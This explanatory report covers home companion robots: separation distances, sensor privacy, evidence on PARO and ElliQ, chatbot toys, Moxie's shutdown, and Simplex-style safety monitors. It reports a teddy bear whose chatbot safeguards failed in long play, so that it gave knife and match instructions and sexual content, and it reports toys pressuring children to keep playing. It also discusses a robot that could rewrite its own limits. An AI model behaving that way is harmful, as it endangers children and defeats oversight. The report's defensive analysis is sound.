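Contact detection is much better at ending a squeeze than at softening a blow. In the spring model used for contact limits, the force of a 3 kg robot arm on an adult's chest peaks about 17 milliseconds after first touch. The observer may respond within that time, but the motors still have to stop the arm. Detection helps a person trapped against a wall far more, because the robot can release them before the pressure builds up.

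### How much distance is enough?

To avoid contact altogether, a robot has to stop before a person reaches it. Hoffmann explains the calculation that industry uses for the protective separation distance:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

The reaction time covers detecting the person, processing the signal and issuing the stop command. The stopping time runs from that command until the robot is still. If a robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily for 0.2 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m before it stops. The robot covers 0.05 m before it brakes and another 0.05 m while braking, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.58 m.

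| Case | Person's speed | Reaction time | Stopping time | Robot's speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.6 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m |
| Robot at half speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.53 m |
| Running child | 3 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 m/s | 1.00 m |
| Slow detection | 1.6 m/s | 1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 m/s | 2.47 m |
| Faster walking robot that needs a second to stop | 1.6 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.4 m/s | 2.60 m |

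Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by only 5 cm, because most of it comes from the person's movement. Slow detection adds nearly two metres, and detection would take about one second if the robot left it to a language-model planner. The last row uses the walking speed listed on 1X's *NEO* product page and an assumed stopping time. A two-legged robot can't stop just by locking its joints in mid-stride, so a stopping time of a fifth of a second would be optimistic.

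The result also depends on where the measurement starts. In one of Hoffmann's worked cases, the distance is 1.17 m, calculated from the base of the robot arm. Adding the arm's 0.8 m reach brings it to 1.97 m.

In a hallway 1 m wide, the first robot can't keep its distance from people. If it is 40 cm wide and stands against one wall, it leaves 60 cm, and a passing adult fills most of that. The robot therefore has to stop before the person arrives and stay still until they have gone. Someone with a walking frame may then be unable to get past, but if the robot backs out of the way, it is moving close to a person again.

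Distance alone can't protect people in many homes. In a hallway, sensors can slow the robot early. But where contact is unavoidable, safety depends on limiting the robot's force, as Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024) note in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

### What worries people

The sensors that help a robot find a toddler in a dark hallway can also record the toddler. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults about this in March and April 2024. All had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots on sale, including Loona, EBO X and Astro, into one imaginary product and told participants it was real. They then described seven situations, such as buying the robot for a child or using it for medical help, and didn't mention privacy or security until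 the last part of the interview.

About half the participants worried about audio and video recording. Only a few worried about the robot's ability to move around and map the home. Most had little concern about buying a robot for themselves, but most had at least one privacy or security concern about a child using it. They were more comfortable giving one to an older relative, though they worried that the relative would find it hard to use. Nobody raised the risk that an AI model might memorise private information in training and reveal it to someone else.

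Participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was recording, covers for its sensors, parental controls, and a way to review and delete data. One asked for a physical "kill switch" that would stop all recording.

The study is good evidence of what people think of when they first hear about such a robot. It can't show how common these views are, because "most" here means 11 to 14 people. It also gives only younger adults' views of what older people and children need. Few participants had lived with a robot, which may explain the lack of concern about mapping. A map of the home and a record of movement through it can reveal who sleeps where and when the house is empty.

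### What one humanoid sends home

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined what a Unitree G1 humanoid sends to outside servers. They intercepted the data inside the robot just before encryption, during a ten-minute session on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a status message of about 4.5 kilobytes with its battery voltages and temperatures, its orientation, the torque and temperature of its joints, a list of running services, and the load on its computer.

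A maker can use these readings of the robot's own state to diagnose faults. But at 288 messages a day, they would probably also show when a household gets up and how often it uses the robot.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same robot, makes the more alarming claim in its summary that the robot also sends sound and pictures. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their limited inspection did not confirm this. They showed only that the robot could send such data, since they found microphone and camera data moving inside it and software capable of streaming video to the cloud.

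The amount of data also suggests that the robot wasn't sending video. Over the ten minutes, it sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of about 2.5 kilobits a second. Even poor video needs many times that rate, and ordinary phone-quality speech needs several times as much. The longer report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second, which would come to about 77 megabytes over the ten minutes, some 400 times the counted total. That may be the speed of short bursts, but it can't be the average.

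A transcript of everything said in a room would easily fit into 2.5 kilobits a second. The byte counts also exclude the robot's voice-chat service, which has its own connection to a different server that the researchers say could carry transcripts. Ten minutes of data from one robot can't rule out recording at other times.

Mayoral-Vilches found no way for an owner to opt out and no notice that the robot was sending data. In the *Privacy Policy* for its Go app, Unitree promises that users can access, correct and delete their personal information, but an app policy is a poor substitute for telling people that the robot sends data to a server every five minutes. Both papers recommend a type of AI defence developed by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, so their measurements deserve more weight than their warnings about espionage.

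Smaller robots also send data out. The Chinese maker UBTECH states in its *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* that users' voice data goes to Alibaba's cloud for speech recognition. The owner can watch live pictures from the camera in an app, and UBTECH says it doesn't store them. Anyone who gets into the owner's account could presumably watch too, and intruders have already accessed the cameras of some robots.

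### What a remote operator can see

A 1X operator sees through NEO's two wide-angle cameras, which are at about an adult's eye height, SMARTmania reports. The operator can also hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide letters on the table. 1X also lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

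Blurring a person also depends on detecting them first. If the blurring relies on the same kind of network that the robot uses to avoid people, both systems could miss a child in an unusual position, leaving the child unblurred in the operator's view.

1X says that sharing data is optional, but the company has a strong reason to want the data because it trains NEO on these sessions. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale, where NEO works better if its owner gives up more data. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports that he also expects teleoperation will never disappear.

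1X's written terms are less specific than its promises. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, orders and job applications, but doesn't mention pictures or sound from a robot. An owner therefore can't find a commitment on blurring there, or learn how long 1X keeps a recording.

Banning remote viewing could be dangerous until robots can reliably notice when people get too close and respond safely by themselves. At Tau Robotics, which rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco, technicians wear virtual-reality goggles to see through the robots' cameras, and the company trains its AI on the video. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg warns that the cameras could capture bills and receipts. But the technicians also watch for people who get too close, and can make the robot lie down on the floor.

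### Privacy measures and their cost in safety

Processing images on board is the best remedy because it improves privacy and safety. The robot can find a person in the picture, keep only their position and delete the image. It also doesn't have to wait for a server before it stops. The owner still has to trust the maker, since a software update could start sending the images out.

Depth images reveal much less than video. They show the shape of a person and a table but not the text of a letter, and faces are harder to recognise. The robot can use them to avoid furniture, but it may not be able to tell a bottle of medicine from a bottle of vitamins. Many depth cameras calculate distance from a pair of ordinary or infrared pictures, and some, including the RealSense model in the G1, also contain a colour camera. Detailed pictures therefore still exist inside the robot, so the hardware should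 prevent them from leaving the sensor.

A physical shutter gives the strongest protection against unwanted pictures because it blocks the camera whatever the software does, but it also prevents the robot from seeing. Bell and colleagues relay a proposal that cameras on social robots should be off by default, which makes sense for a tabletop robot that never moves. A walking robot with no other way to detect people would find them only by bumping into them, so it should not walk while the shutter is closed. The owner can close the shutter whenever the robot is on its charger.

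Switching off a robot's microphone has little effect on obstacle avoidance, but the robot will no longer respond to a shout of "stop" or a call for help after a fall. That is a good reason never to make voice the only way to stop a robot.

No-go rooms keep out the robot's cameras, weight and moving parts while leaving all its sensors in place. But the robot can't help in those rooms, and an owner will often choose the bathroom, where an older person may need help most. The robot can also cross the boundary if it misjudges its own position, and its camera can still see in from the hallway through an open door.

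Owners can also block outside traffic at the router, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends for the G1. But the G1 uses the same servers for status reports and software updates, so blocking them may also block fixes for safety faults. Boston Dynamics lets owners of Spot, its industrial robot dog, choose which service logs to send, according to its *Spot Privacy Notice*. This is better than all or nothing, but owners can't check what they are sending because the company encrypts the logs so that only it can read them.

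A maker could avoid much of this conflict by giving the safety system its own sensors. A low-resolution depth sensor and sensors in the robot's joints could send data to a small processor that has no network connection and can only slow or stop the robot. The owner could then cover the colour camera and switch off the microphone, and the robot would still stop for a toddler. The extra hardware would add some weight and cost, and the maker would have to test whether the simpler sensors can detect a child on the floor.

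## What does the companionship do to the people who live with it?

Makers sell companion robots mainly for their effect on people's feelings, and most studies of that effect involve older people. The best trials found small improvements over a few weeks. Far fewer studies have looked for harm, and hardly any have followed people after they lost the robot.

### A robot seal against the same seal switched off

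*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones et al., 2017) reports an early large trial of PARO, involving 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomised whole homes rather than individuals so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seals. In nine homes, each participant had PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, participants had a PARO with its robotic features disabled, in effect a plush toy. The remaining nine homes continued usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a fixed introduction, then let the person use it as they liked, so any effect came from the seal and not from a visitor's encouragement.

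Other assistants used video to measure how long people looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure or agitation. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores within them. Moyle and colleagues consider 0.2 small and 0.6 medium.

| Outcome over ten weeks | PARO against the switched-off seal | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | No seal to look at |
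| Talking | 0.29 | No seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, from video | No clear difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 means about 58% of people with PARO showed more pleasure than the average person without it. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

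The motors and sensors made people look at the seal and talk more, but they had no clear advantage over a soft toy for mood or agitation. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home short of money could use a soft toy, and that PARO should never replace staff time. Part of the effect was novelty. In separate weekly comparisons with usual care, the gain in pleasure was 0.78 in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefit was gone. Australia's public health research council paid for the trial. PARO's inventor lent five of the seals, though the results were not especially favourable to PARO.

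The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from PARO, although staff most want to calm the most agitated residents. In 2026, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one session a week with three among 85 people in six group homes. After a month, the burden on carers had fallen by 3.3 points more in the group with three sessions. Symptoms fell by 2.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 0.15, so this may have been chance. Everyone in the trial had the robot, so the trial can't show whether PARO works better than a toy.

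### Robots that talk to older people

The most careful test of a talking robot is Murayama and Takase (2025), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, which randomised 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half had a small tabletop robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks and half had nothing. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 20 to 80. That is less than half the 7-point difference the researchers had planned the trial around, which an earlier PARO trial had found and which they considered meaningful.

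It is also doubtful whether the robot itself caused the improvement. Human operators, working in shifts day and night, read each message and wrote a sympathetic reply for BOCCO emo to read out. The trial shows that lonely people felt somewhat better when a person answered them about five times a day, and replies from a language model might not have the same effect.

ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop robot, has more users but weaker evidence. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had used it for at least 30 days. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. The survey had no control group, respondents used the robot more than non-respondents did, and staff of its maker, Intuition Robotics, co-wrote the paper. ElliQ itself presented the questions, so people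 who had come to like it may have been reluctant to say that it hadn't helped.

Some press reports give a larger figure, such as Hoodline's (2026) "roughly 95% reduction in loneliness" in New York State's programme, which has placed about 750 robots. But the state's director for the aging told Fortune (2023) that 95% of users reported *a* reduction. Each user's reduction could have been tiny. The claim was based on a sample of 107 people. ElliQ's company blog gives 95.9% for the same survey of 173 people in which Broadbent and colleagues found 80%, presumably by counting weaker answers. The usage figures are more informative. Active users in New York interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day for 23 minutes in total, or 37 seconds each time, which sounds more like passing remarks than long conversations.

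South Korea subsidises robots such as the Hyodol doll for older people in poorer areas. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites studies in which Hyodol users became less depressed and took their medicine more reliably. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes an analysis that sorted Hyodol users into three types. Loneliness and depression fell in some types, but not by a statistically significant amount. The same review includes a two-month study of another care robot, with 30 people in each group, that did find less loneliness and depression. A small short-term benefit is likely for people who live alone and want such a robot, but nobody has shown that it lasts.

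### Dependence and human contact

Attachment is common and not in itself a harm. Many of ElliQ's early users called it a friend. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 19 families with a reading robot. Four years later, 18 of them still kept the robot, even though the children had outgrown it. A person who is dependent on a robot, and not only attached to it, copes worse without it than if they had never had it. To measure dependence, researchers would have to take the robot away and compare the former users with people who never had one.

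The Queensland trial came close to doing this. Anger rose slightly in the PARO group in the first and fifth weeks, and the videos showed that a few people got angry when an assistant took the seal away. Other causes were being interrupted while doing something and other residents handling the seal. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the PARO group showed no clear drop in mood compared with usual care. That is mildly reassuring about 45 minutes a week with a seal, but it is weak evidence about a robot that starts conversations all day.

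ElliQ starts conversations because its makers want to reach people who would not begin one themselves. This surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots intrusive or patronising. Annoyance at least protects users from becoming dependent on the robot. Those who welcome every prompt are most at risk, yet they would appear as successes in a satisfaction survey.

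There is little sign that users of companion robots withdraw from other people, at least at first. Murayama and Takase asked how often participants met or phoned friends and relatives, and found no significant change over four weeks. In the ElliQ survey, 56% said that the robot helped them connect with other people.

The greater danger is that other people withdraw from those who live with the robots. South Korea pays for these robots partly because it lacks care workers, and a care home that buys a robot seal may later cut an afternoon shift. The 2026 PARO trial found a lower burden on carers, which could mean that staff had more time for residents or that they had begun to spend less time with them. A trial that counts residents' social contacts for a month can't detect a staffing cut made a year later. Care homes could record staff hours per resident before and after buying robots, which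 would be much easier than measuring loneliness.

### The pressure to confide

People may tell a robot private things without being asked. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Sayis and Gunes in which people told a robot more about themselves during a wellbeing exercise than they told a smart speaker. Their mood improved with the robot but not with the speaker. In another study the paper cites, participants disclosed more when they were stressed, lonely or in a low mood. The robot therefore collects the most private information when people are least inclined to be careful, though the same openness may be part of why it helps them.

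Makers have a reason to encourage people to confide in their robots. Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" in ElliQ can be gauged by how often, how consistently and how deeply a person talks to it. By that measure, if a lonely man tells the robot about his debts, it counts as a sign that he trusts it more and that the product is working better. The terms of service also include his consent to share the data with partners.

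People can reveal things about themselves to a robot without talking to it. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a model that inferred whether people were at risk of depression from the way they used the Hyodol doll. The model identified most of those at risk but also raised many false alarms. A health worker's visit may be welcome even after a false alarm, but people should know beforehand that the way they use the doll, including patting it, can lead to a visit.

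### Is it wrong to let someone think the seal is alive?

The best-known case against robot pets in care is Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). It argues that people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to feel that they are. A robot cannot love anyone, so a person who is comforted by its affection is mistaken, and whoever gave them the robot hoping they would make that mistake has wronged them. The resident's smile does not answer this objection, because the deception was meant to produce it. A daughter might visit less often because her mother now seems content with a robot seal. The mother would be right to feel betrayed if she could understand the arrangement, and the fact that her dementia makes her easier to deceive does not make the deception any fairer.

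Russell Blackford answered an earlier version of the argument in *Robots and Reality* (2012). He agrees that wanting the truth is a virtue but says that it allows exceptions. People cry at films and talk to photographs of the dead, and sentimentality about a robot pet is a similar, fairly harmless indulgence. A defender can go further in the case of severe dementia. If a woman can no longer remember that the seal is a machine, a visitor who tells her so every afternoon disappoints her each time without giving her any lasting knowledge. Correcting her would take away a source of comfort for the sake of a truth she can't use, which would serve the visitor's principles more than her interests.

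The Queensland trial bears on this dispute. The switched-off seal did about as well for mood as the working one. If most participants knew it was a toy, the comfort came from holding something soft and required no deception. But some may have taken the switched-off seal for an animal too. Moyle and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought the seal was alive, so it would be worth asking in the next trial.

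Blackford seems right about a robotic pet that nobody lies about. The Sparrows' argument is much stronger when the product makes claims about feelings or someone uses it to replace visits. Hyodol is closer to these cases than PARO is. It asks its user to hold its hand after taking a pill, and *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* explains that Hyodol's makers designed it to simulate a grandchild.

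China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,000 advance orders for UBTECH's U1, a series of lifelike, full-size humanoids with a language model that the company says recognises over 20 emotions. UBTECH says the robots offer "emotional companionship" and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", but buyers will decide for themselves whether to treat them as partners.

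### Toys with a chatbot inside

Young children can't be expected to understand that a talking bear is only imitating a friend, and what they talk to is often a language model built for adults. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG tested several of these toys for its yearly report *Trouble in Toyland*. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singaporean firm FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and in long conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The safeguards mostly held in short exchanges but weakened after ten minutes or more, and children play for longer than that. Some toys also responded with dismay when the tester wanted to stop, which puts pressure on a child to keep playing.

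OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys for a safety review. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month, with newer OpenAI models listed as options. A better model may well refuse more, but a review of about a week can't show that it still does so after an hour with a four-year-old.

Other toys had similar faults. In December, NBC News found that a toy called Miiloo gave instructions for sharpening a knife. Common Sense Media, which rates products for families, judged 27% of the answers in its tests unsuitable for children. In January 2026, it advised against such toys for children aged five and under. The same month, two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu, a talking dinosaur. Bondu's maker fixed the flaw quickly after they reported it.

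Testers choose their questions to provoke bad answers, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how often a child would hear one at home. But the testers didn't need clever tricks, and a child can easily ask where the matches are.

The effect on a child's development is much less clear. One participant in Axelsson and colleagues' workshops wondered whether a bond with a robot could distort a child's attachment to people. The worry is reasonable, but testing it would mean following children for years, and toys with language models have not been around that long.

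### When Moxie's servers closed

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. The Californian company Embodied sold it for $799 to help children practise taking turns, making eye contact and handling their emotions, and it reached tens of thousands of American families. Its conversations ran through Embodied's servers, and it could do almost nothing without them.

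In early December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. It warned that the service could end within days but gave no firm date, and it offered most buyers no refund. Videos soon spread of children sobbing and begging their parents to save their robot friend.

Embodied also sent a letter to help parents explain the closure, written in the name of the fictional laboratory that Moxie was supposed to come from. Yang and colleagues dismiss it as lip service. The letter spared parents from having to explain the role of investors to a young child, but it kept up the story just when the child most needed to hear that Moxie was a machine.

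Later that month, Embodied announced OpenMoxie, free software that lets a home computer replace the company's servers. To use it, a family had to install one last update while the old servers were still running, then set up the server program and open a paid account with OpenAI, whose model generated the robot's replies. Yang and colleagues call this damage control, because few parents had the skills and nobody was left to support them. That is a little harsh, since the company had no money and could have released nothing. But the robot still relied partly on a company's servers, now OpenAI's, and parents became responsible for running a children's chatbot.

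Jibo, a tabletop robot for families, had come to a similar end in 2019, when it played its owners a farewell message about its servers shutting down and then danced.

### Who should plan for the end?

Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults four minutes of the children's videos and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but they also blamed developers, marketers, parents and the government. Democrats tended to stress the company's failures and Republicans the parents' judgement. Participants were almost evenly divided on whether a company should have to keep such a robot running after it closes, even after watching children cry. Some asked who would pay. Others thought the attachment was unhealthy and should end, or that children have to learn about loss. Participants were not chosen for having owned a Moxie, so the survey shows what the public thinks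 is fair, not what helped the families.

From these answers, Yang and colleagues proposed that makers, parents and government share responsibility. Makers would build in basic offline functions and warn buyers that children may become attached. Before selling a robot, they would also have to plan for closure through insurance, money held in escrow by a third party or a documented handover. Parents would set limits and explain that the robot is not alive, and government would set minimum rules. The proposal also includes a dashboard that analyses the child's language for signs of attachment, to protect the child from confiding too much. The dashboard seems a mistake, since it would mean recording and studying everything the child confides.

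Some software companies already place their code in escrow with a third party, which releases it if the company fails. For Moxie, the code alone would have given families roughly what OpenMoxie gave them, but sooner and without the rush to install an update. To keep the robot talking for a family with no technical skills, the escrow would also need the keys that let a new server connect to the robots, an operator willing to run that server, and money. One participant suggested that customers pay $10 a month, which over two years comes to $240 per robot, or 30% of Moxie's price. The money would have to be held in a trust that neither the company nor its creditors can reach, since a failing company will otherwise spend it.

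Functions that run on the robot itself would have helped more reliably, though they would have offered less. A robot of Moxie's generation could not have run a large language model by itself, but it could have stored stories, games, songs and some recorded replies, as one participant proposed. A child might find the simpler Moxie disappointing or even upsetting, as though the friend had fallen ill. But it would let a family say goodbye over months rather than days, and parents could choose when to put the robot away. The maker has to build these functions before the first sale, because a company about to close doesn't have the staff or time to add them.

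The cheapest measure is to give families notice before the service ends. If Embodied had set aside enough money for 90 days of service, every family could have installed the update and prepared their child, whether or not they ever used OpenMoxie.

### What a body adds

Adults have also mourned changes to Replika, a companion chatbot with no body, according to studies cited by Yang and colleagues. So attachment, dependence and disclosure don't require a robot. Research on chatbots is therefore a fair guide to the kinds of harm to expect from robots, but a worse guide to how common or severe those harms will be.

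The experiment with the smart speaker suggests that a body makes people disclose more, although it covered only one kind of exercise, not months of living together. In the Queensland trial, a soft body without any behaviour gave most of the comfort, while the behaviour held people's attention. A robot with a language model adds conversation to both, and it stays in the room when a phone would be put away. It also overhears visitors who never agreed to talk to it.

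There seems to be no trial in which people lived for months with the same language model, some in a robot and some on a phone, while researchers tracked their dependence on it, their contact with other people and their reaction to losing it. The toy tests also didn't measure whether a child believes a bear more readily than a tablet that gives the same answer.

ElliQ would be a good robot for such a trial. Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults* describes a planned trial in which half the participants get ElliQ at once and the rest wait. This design can show whether ElliQ is better than nothing. Elizabeth Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step should be to give half the participants ElliQ and the other half "something else". If that other half got ElliQ's software on an ordinary tablet, the trial would also measure what the body contributes.

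## How much should the robot be allowed to do on its own?

Autonomy covers several abilities that a maker can grant or withhold separately. ElliQ, for example, chooses when to start a conversation but can't leave its table, while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around the whole flat by itself but has almost nothing to choose.

### Four kinds of autonomy

Take a small humanoid, about the size of Sprout, that tidies toys in a family's living room.

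| Ability | What the robot might do with it | How to limit that ability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Decide that the room needs tidying | It starts only when someone asks |
| Choosing steps | Move a chair to reach the blocks behind it | It follows a fixed sequence and stops if a chair is in the way |
| Moving without supervision | Tidy while the family is asleep | It moves only while an adult is in the room |
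| Changing its own software | Adjust its grasping network after each failed grasp | The network stays fixed until the maker has tested a new version |

A family could let this robot plan its own steps but allow it to start only when asked. They could also let it tidy alone at night if it follows a fixed sequence. Permission to change its own software needs the most care, because a robot that can rewrite the file containing its other limits can remove them. The maker should store those limits where the learning software can't change them.

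### From a task list to a human operator

The simplest limit is a fixed list of tasks. If the list doesn't include opening the oven, no instruction can make the planner choose it. But the tasks have to be narrow. "Pick up an object" and "go to a person" both sound harmless, but together they let the robot bring a knife to a toddler. A narrower task, such as "put blocks in the toy box", carries much less of that risk.

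A robot can also be barred from certain rooms and from handling certain objects. A room limit works as long as the robot can locate itself, while an object limit also requires it to recognise the object. A list of permitted objects is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would let the robot pick up a pill from the carpet if it didn't recognise it. With a list of permitted objects, the robot would leave the pill alone.

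Caps on speed and force don't require the robot to recognise anything, so they still work when it mistakes a child for a cushion. But they slow down every task. At 0.25 m/s, the robot takes 24 seconds to cross a 6 m room, compared with 12 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

The robot can also ask before doing something risky. Someone has to decide in advance which acts count as risky, and the robot has to recognise them. If it asks 40 times a day, its owner will soon say yes without listening. It also has to identify who is answering, since the yes could come from a four-year-old or a television. The robot should treat silence as a no, and it should ask before picking up a hot pan so that it isn't holding the pan while it waits.

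Handing over to a person is the most complex of these limits, because it needs a connection, a trained operator and enough time. If the operator takes five seconds to understand the scene, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s will already have moved 2.5 m, and the operator will be too late. The robot should therefore stop before calling for help.

Even an expert who is watching can be too slow. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to pull up. As he made the third call, an automatic system on the jet levelled the wings and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

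### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

That system is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked controller overrides a complex one when it nears a safety limit. The student was the complex controller here, but a neural network or a language model can fill that role.

A well-known design for limiting what a robot does on its own is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

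Suppose the tidying robot is walking along a landing towards the top of the stairs at 0.5 m/s. Its complex controller proposes to keep going. A simple monitor predicts where the robot will be a tenth of a second later, then checks whether the backup controller could still stop it from there. The backup only brakes, at 1 m/s², so it needs 12.5 cm. At 30 cm from the edge, another step of 5 cm leaves 25 cm, and the monitor lets the command through. At 15 cm, another step would leave only 10 cm. The monitor rejects the command, the backup brakes at once, and the robot stops 2.5 cm from the edge. A real robot would need a larger margin, but the logic would be the same. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in one line:

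command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's command

The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but an accident can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, which no driver could stop in time. The robot would also be unable to stop in time if it were 10 cm from the stairs and heading toward them at 0.5 m/s.

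The monitor can check whether the robot could recover from a command instead of judging whether the command is correct. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it can be possible to check for recovery even when a controller is too complex for anyone to check that its commands are right. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. Its backup uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

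A safety monitor suits companion robots well because their makers keep replacing the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety check when that controller changes, and that the check gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. The same monitor could therefore keep the robot off the stairs whether the error came from a language model's plan, a careless remote operator or a faulty update.

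It can do so only if none of them can alter the monitor. Sha's design requires this protection, and also requires that the backup run on time and keep working when the complex part fails. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program on the robot's main computer isn't protected, because an update with full control of that computer could rewrite it. Sha's group proposed building the simple controller into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Sprout's separate safety processor provides some of this protection.

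Simplex can also make a robot less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that the complex controller can operate only within the backup controller's certified safe region. If the maker has certified the tidying robot's brakes only for dry wooden floors, the monitor has to stop it at the edge of every carpet. Their method computes the safe region while the robot runs, for its current conditions, and chooses among several backup controllers.

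### Slowing down before the limit

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, whatever its AI model decides. A control barrier function can create such a zone. It slows the robot gradually, whereas Simplex intervenes later and switches all control to the backup.

The designer picks a quantity h(x) that is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot has to keep h(x) ≥ 0. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the mathematician Nagumo worked out in the 1940s what this requires at the limit itself, where h must not be falling. The newer method applies a condition everywhere:

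dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. (Ames and colleagues allow a more general function of h in place of αh.)

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a person who is standing still, so h is the distance minus 0.3 m. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, and dh/dt is −v. The condition becomes

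v ≤ α × (distance − 0.3 m)

At a distance of 0.8 m, with α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m/s.

| Distance to the person | h | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | Approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | No further approach |
| 0.2 m | −0.1 m | The robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

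A robot that starts at 0.8 m and always approaches as fast as the condition allows is 0.48 m away after one second and 0.32 m away after three. In theory it never reaches 0.3 m. The last row covers a robot that is too close because of noise or an error in its model. Ames and colleagues stress that the condition then drives it back out.

The filter changes the planner's command as little as possible. At a distance of 0.8 m, it reduces a command of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s but leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. Jäger and colleagues mention that such filters can cause chattering, a drawback in which the command flips rapidly back and forth. A robot that twitches near people will probably unsettle them even if it never touches anyone.

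### What the guarantee leaves out

All of this depends on the measured distance. If the depth camera overestimates every distance by 0.3 m, the robot slows down smoothly but doesn't stop until it touches the person. If the robot doesn't detect the person at all, as with a baby lying below its lidar beam, there is no h to keep positive. A wrong model of the robot causes similar problems. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

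If someone walks towards the robot at 1 m/s from 0.8 m away, the formula gives a retreat speed of 0.5 m/s. If there is a wall behind the robot, it can't retreat, and the guarantee no longer holds.

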